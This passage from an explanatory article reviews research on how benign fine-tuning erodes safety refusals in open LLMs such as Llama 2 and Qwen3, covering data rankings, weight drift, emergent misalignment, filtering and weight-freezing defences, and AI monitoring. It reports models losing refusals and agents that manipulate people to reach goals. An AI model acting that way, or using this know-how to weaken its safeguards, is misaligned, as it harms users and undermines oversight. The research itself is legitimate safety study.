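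*Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (Hsiung, Pang and colleagues, 2025) adds evidence about format. The researchers sorted Alpaca into 20 groups by representation and took 100 random examples from a group of list questions. These did 15.7% more damage to safety than He and colleagues' top 100, again without using harmful examples as a reference.

Their main argument is that fine-tuning weakens safety more when its data resembles the data used in safety training. Meta has not released its safety data, so the team did its own safety training on the base Llama 2 models. Some models received the safety examples most similar to the later fine-tuning task, and others received the least similar. After fine-tuning, the first group usually gave harmful answers more often, by up to 10.33 percentage points. That largest gap came from 13-billion-weight models, but the high-similarity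 ones were already about 6 points worse on average before fine-tuning. The 7-billion-weight models started almost level, and their gaps on benign tasks were 3 to 7 points. Randomly chosen safety data sometimes did worse than the most similar data, which the theory does not predict. The amount of safety data appears to matter more than its similarity. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the 7-billion-weight model trained on the full set of about 7,700 safety examples gave harmful answers 32.3% of the time, while those trained on 1,000 did so between 45.3% and 56.3% of the time.

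The best support for the shared-direction conjecture comes from Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*. They measured which way the weights move when a model trains on harmful data, then tracked the weights during benign fine-tuning. In all six combinations of model and dataset, the weights drifted steadily in the harmful direction. They hardly moved along the direction associated with safety training. In Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, much of the drift came early, while a safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The drift then slowed, but the score fell below 1.

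This could explain how a similarity of 0.05 can matter. Many small weight changes in the same direction add up over a training run, and the model may keep refusing harmful requests until its weights have moved past some limit. It would also explain why a measurement at the start of training predicts the final damage so poorly.

Two other papers examine how fine-tuning weakens refusals. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) finds that after benign fine-tuning, models that take spoken input still detect harmful requests but no longer refuse them. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) similarly argues that fine-tuning disrupts a mechanism near the model's output that carries out refusals. Both fit the idea that models trained on lists become less likely to start with a refusal, although neither tests lists.

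### Do newer models show the effect?

Benign fine-tuning still weakens refusals in newer models, but He and colleagues' rankings are much less reliable for those models. Wang, Zhang and colleagues applied both rankings to Alpaca and Dolly for Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. They divided each ranked dataset into five levels of risk, trained on 1,000 examples from each level and measured the harmful-response rate. If a ranking works, the rate should fall from the highest-risk level to the lowest. It never did with the representation ranking, and it did in only one of six cases with the gradient ranking. On Qwen3-8B with Dolly, training on the examples that the gradient ranking rated most dangerous produced a rate of 3.5%, while training on those in the middle produced 38.7%.

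He and colleagues designed their rankings to find a small number of damaging examples, not to order a whole dataset, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues were promoting a ranking of their own. Still, the poor ordering is a serious weakness, because an auditor needs to know which data is safe to keep. The newer ranking put the levels in the right order in 10 of 12 cases. It also uses a harmful and a safe reference, and when the team removed the safe one in a test on Qwen3-8B, it no longer ordered the levels correctly. That supports He and colleagues' decision to use two references, even though their own version did poorly.

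*Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested the 100 Alpaca examples that He and colleagues ranked highest and found little effect. On Llama 3.1 8B, the average harm rating was 1.59 out of 5, compared with 1.13 after ordinary Alpaca data and 4.64 after harmful data. On Llama 3.2 3B it was 1.20, and on Qwen3-4B it was 1.04, barely above the minimum. The team used LoRA instead of training all the weights, which may have reduced the damage. But Wang, Zhang and colleagues also used LoRA and saw large effects, so LoRA can't be the whole explanation. The harm from benign data evidently varies a great deal with the details of training.

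Wang, Hu and colleagues also propose a different cause. Safety-trained models refuse some harmless questions because the wording sounds dangerous. Training a model to answer such questions teaches it to replace a refusal with an answer, and it may then do the same with harmful requests. The team compared four datasets with identical answers, in which the model had initially refused between 6% and 88% of the questions. The harm rating after training rose from 1.07 to 2.03 as the share of refusals increased, although there was only one run for each dataset. To check that the change from refusing to answering was responsible, the team also trained the model to refuse the same questions. Those models refused most or all harmless requests as well, so the test could not show whether the change was responsible.

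This account fits the weak result on Llama 3.1, which had initially refused only 2% of He and colleagues' examples. It does not easily explain why similar examples weakened Llama 2's safety so much, unless Llama 2 had refused many more of them. Wang, Hu and colleagues did not test Llama 2. Benign data may well weaken refusals in more than one way.

The broader effect does not depend on any particular ranking. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on school mathematics substantially weakened safety in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, though less than harmful data did. In the audio study, benign data chosen for its closeness to harmful data raised the success rate of harmful requests from single digits to as much as 87.12%. The examples that Wang, Zhang and colleagues rated most dangerous also affected larger models, with harmful requests succeeding 55.1% of the time on Qwen3-14B and 28.9%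 on Qwen3-32B. These are open models, however, and much smaller than the leading commercial systems.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow task can also make it behave badly in unrelated areas, which is known as emergent misalignment. Jan Betley and colleagues described it in 2025 in models they had trained to write insecure code. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, by Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), describes the misalignment as broad but uneven across test questions. The researchers found that a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning could predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. Fine-tuning also shifted this activity in similar ways on the training and test questions. The representation ranking by He and colleagues depends on a similar idea, that training on one kind of text affects other kinds that the model represents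 similarly.

The two effects are still different. Insecure code is flawed training data, unlike a list of tips for saving money. In addition, He and colleagues tested their models only on harmful requests. Their results show that the models became more willing to help with such requests, but not whether they would suggest anything harmful when asked an ordinary question.

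## Can the damage be prevented, and what does Xia plan to study next?

If some harmless examples weaken refusals more than others, developers could leave out the worst ones. They could also freeze the weights that produce refusals during fine-tuning. Xia co-authored small tests of both ideas, and neither produced a dependable defence.

### Choosing safer training data

Luxi He and colleagues tried the first idea on GSM8K, a dataset of school maths problems. They ranked the problems with their gradient method, which compares each example with harmful and safe answers to the same requests. They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 problems at a time and measured its harmful-response rate and its accuracy on 500 GSM8K test questions. The table gives averages, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

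| Training data | Harmful-response rate | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0% | 18.4% |
| 100 random problems | 41.0% (17.5) | 21.0% (1.4) |
| 100 ranked most dangerous | 53.4% (4.0) | 21.0% (2.0) |
| 100 ranked safest | 19.4% (16.0) | 19.2% (1.7) |

The problems ranked safest produced less than half the harmful-response rate of random ones. This gap of 21.6 points is suggestive but not conclusive. Rates varied so much across the five runs for each group that the gap is only about twice its standard error (the uncertainty due to that variation). The gap between the most dangerous and the safest problems is much clearer, at more than four times its standard error.

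He and colleagues describe the accuracy of the three fine-tuned models as similar, and conclude that their method can find data that is still helpful but much less harmful. However, fine-tuning on 100 problems barely improved accuracy. The model answered about 13 more of the 500 questions correctly after training on random problems, and about 4 more after training on the safest-ranked ones. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, so the test cannot show whether the safer data kept the benefit of training. A harmful-response rate of 19.4% is also poor for a model that started at 0%.

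A developer would normally want to keep most of a dataset and remove only the dangerous part, but He and colleagues leave the selection of larger safe sets from GSM8K's roughly 8,500 problems to future work. The result also depends on the ranking method. With the method that compares representations, which takes less compute, the 100 problems ranked safest produced a rate of 47.3%, worse than a random choice would have, while the 100 ranked most dangerous produced only 18.3%.

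Filtering is harder still because the damage also depends on the training settings. Luxi He and colleagues found that smaller batches (fewer examples per weight update) tended to do more damage to safety, so the same data can be fairly safe in one training run and harmful in another. To find examples that do damage under many settings, they suggest adding gradients from later in training.

Developers might be able to reformat the data instead of discarding it. Rewriting ordinary answers as lists had made them far more damaging, so rewriting lists as prose might make them safer. The list experiment does not show that this would work, but it would be easy to test, and if it does work, developers could keep the content.

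Other researchers have since developed filters for other kinds of unwanted behaviour. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues represented traits such as flattery and making things up as directions in a model's internal activity. To judge a dataset before training, they compared its answers with the model's own answers and measured how far the difference pointed in a trait's direction. This score predicted how strongly the model would show the trait after fine-tuning. It also identified problematic examples that another language model had read and passed. The main tests covered malice, flattery and invented facts, so they do not show that the method would preserve a model's refusals.

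The most promising ranking for refusals so far is by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, and it usually ordered benign data correctly by risk. But a developer can't tell from even a correct ordering how much data to remove, or how much removing it would reduce performance.

### Protecting the weights behind refusals

The second defence would let developers use whatever data they liked. It depends on finding the weights responsible for refusals, and those weights must be separate from the ones the model needs for everything else. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, measured how far the two sets of weights can be separated in Llama 2's 7B and 13B chat models.

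They borrowed a measure of importance from research on pruning. For a weight *w* and a set of examples *D*, it is

$$I(w)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\left|\,w\,\frac{\partial \ell(x)}{\partial w}\right|$$

Here ℓ(*x*) is the model's loss on example *x*, and the fraction is the gradient for *w*. The formula uses the same straight-line approximation as LESS, but estimates the effect of setting a weight to zero instead of taking a training step. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.2 scores 0.1, while a weight of 2 with a gradient of 0.01 scores only 0.02, even though the weight is four times as large.

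Wei and colleagues calculated this score once on refusals of harmful requests and once on answers to ordinary instructions. They found that about 3% of the weights scored high only on refusals, which suggests that these weights matter mainly for safety. Weights that scored high on both also support general ability. They made a similar comparison for ranks, the simple patterns that add up to a full weight matrix, and found that fewer than 100 of the 4,096 ranks, or about 2.5%, mattered mainly for safety.

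To check the measurement, the team disabled these parts of the 7B model. The share of harmful requests it answered rose from zero to more than 90%, while its average accuracy on six general tests stayed above 0.5, compared with 0.58 originally. Wei and colleagues call the effect on general ability mild, but a fall from 0.58 to 0.5 would erase more than a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Guessing would score roughly 0.38, because three of the tests offer two choices per question and three offer about four. One of the experiments on ranks separated safety from general ability more cleanly, as the model answered 71% of harmful requests and its accuracy remained at 0.58.

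Comparing the two scores was essential. When the team disabled the weights with the highest safety scores, without checking whether they also supported general ability, accuracy dropped to about 0.35, no better than guessing. The weights that matter most for refusing are evidently also necessary for producing sensible text. The overlap was greater in the attention layers than in the layers that process each word's representation separately.

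The ability to recognise a harmful request appears to be spread more widely through the model than the ability to refuse it. Wei and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell harmful from harmless instructions, each using the activity of a single attention head. For more than half of the 1,024 heads, the classifier was over 95% accurate. But the heads that best distinguished harmful requests were not necessarily the ones responsible for refusing them. This fits the later finding that audio models still detect harmful requests after benign fine-tuning but no longer refuse them.

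Wei and colleagues tested whether freezing the few weights that appear to matter only for safety would protect a model during fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on examples from Alpaca while keeping the most safety-relevant weights fixed. The table shows the share of 100 harmful requests that the model then answered without a refusal phrase.

| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
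|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 9.6% | 52% | 92% | 94% |
| 28.8% | 38% | 91% | 94% |
| 48.1% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67.3% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing 9.6% of the weights, about three times the share that mattered only for safety, made practically no difference. Freezing two-thirds of the weights helped when the model trained on 10 examples but hardly at all when it trained on 100. Freezing that many would presumably also limit what a developer could teach the model.

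This was a severe test. When He and colleagues also trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 random Alpaca examples, only 18.7% of the resulting answers lacked a refusal phrase, compared with 94% here. The difference probably comes from the training settings, since both teams used the same model and counted refusals in a similar way. Freezing might do better under gentler training, but it would be of limited use if it worked only when the damage would have been small anyway.

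Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes through the network that bypass the original safety mechanism. Wang, Zhang and colleagues later supported this when they found that benign fine-tuning hardly moves the weights along the safety direction. If fine-tuning mostly adds a tendency to comply and leaves the refusal mechanism in place, freezing that mechanism will not prevent the damage.

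The study points to two other possible defences. Removing the weights that mattered least for safety made the model slightly more resistant to some attempts to get around its refusals, and average accuracy stayed above 0.5. Wei and colleagues also propose training models so that safety is harder to separate from general ability. The share of weights that matter only for safety could then measure how fragile a model's safety training is. Their evidence comes only from Llama 2 chat models, so it is unclear whether other models have the same structure. *RefusalGuard*, in a list of COLM 2026 papers on Hugging Face, takes another approach, meant to preserve the patterns of internal activity linked to refusals while the model learns a new task.

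Xia was the sixth of nine authors on the Wei paper. Three others developed the core idea. Xia reviewed earlier work on pruning, the subject of Sheared LLaMA, and discussed the early methods with the colleagues who implemented them. She also co-authored a 2023 paper on how easily users can get around the safety training of open models.

### Training data that strengthens alignment

Fine-tuning data can also make a model behave better. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues experimented on older versions of Claude, Anthropic's language model. They trained one model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. This reduced its misbehaviour to about zero on a test that put the model itself in fictional dilemmas, even though giving advice is quite different from acting well. Training on stories about AI systems that behave well also helped, as did documents about Anthropic's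 statement of how Claude should act and why.

Training directly on cases like those in the test was less useful, because it improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. This is a reason for caution in using a method like LESS to choose data for safety. LESS selects examples that lower the loss on a target set, so it would probably pick cases that closely resemble the test. Those examples may suit a narrow skill but be the wrong choice for teaching good behaviour in general.

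### Xia's current position

A January 2026 copy of Xia's homepage lists the same two posts as Chen's lab page, one as a member of technical staff at OpenAI and the other a professorship in Carnegie Mellon's Machine Learning Department. She gives no start date for the professorship and names no students or research group, so the plans below are hers alone. She stated them before or around the time she finished her doctorate, and they may not describe her work at OpenAI. The five papers featured on the homepage all first appeared in 2023 or 2024.

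### Reasoning and AI scientists

In her spring 2025 lecture, Xia set out three directions: efficient reasoning, AI systems that do science, and safety. The first concerns reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. She asked whether researchers could find more effective patterns of thinking, extend reasoning beyond mathematics and programming, and use it to improve how models handle images. These chains use compute every time someone asks a question, so this work would extend her interest in efficiency from training models to running them. She also listed a case in which others had used SimPO to shorten a model's reasoning.

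Her thesis abstract, in Princeton University's November 2025 notice, proposes "broader data synthesis through agentic processes", which means having AI systems that can carry out multi-step tasks produce new training examples. That would be a change from LESS, which can only choose from existing examples. It would also raise the problem from the benign-data work again, since a system that generates harmless answers in large numbers could unintentionally fill a dataset with lists or very short answers.

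The second direction is an "AI scientist", a system that finds new insights, generates hypotheses and possibly runs experiments with little human oversight. The steps Xia named towards it were identifying problems whose solutions researchers can verify, collecting data and building benchmarks. She had already worked on benchmarks, including LitSearch, which tests how well search systems find scientific papers, and CharXiv, which tests how well models understand realistic charts.

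### AI monitoring AI

Xia discussed the third direction, safety, in the lecture, but the thesis abstract does not include it among her future directions. She argued that the risks grow as models become more capable. Users can easily get chat models to answer requests they would normally refuse, and reasoning models can give more detailed and better organised answers to malicious requests. Agents can also take actions, and may find harmful shortcuts to their goals, such as manipulating people to earn money. She asked how researchers could systematically identify and evaluate such behaviour, and answered "AI monitoring AI!" on her slide.

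Xia did not describe a design or report any experiments. By late 2026, AI companies were using monitors of this kind, though not as a complete safeguard. A monitor checks what a model does, so it would avoid one difficulty with filtering, the need to predict which training examples will cause trouble. Monitoring also matters for her plans for an AI scientist, because a system that works with little human oversight needs another kind of check.
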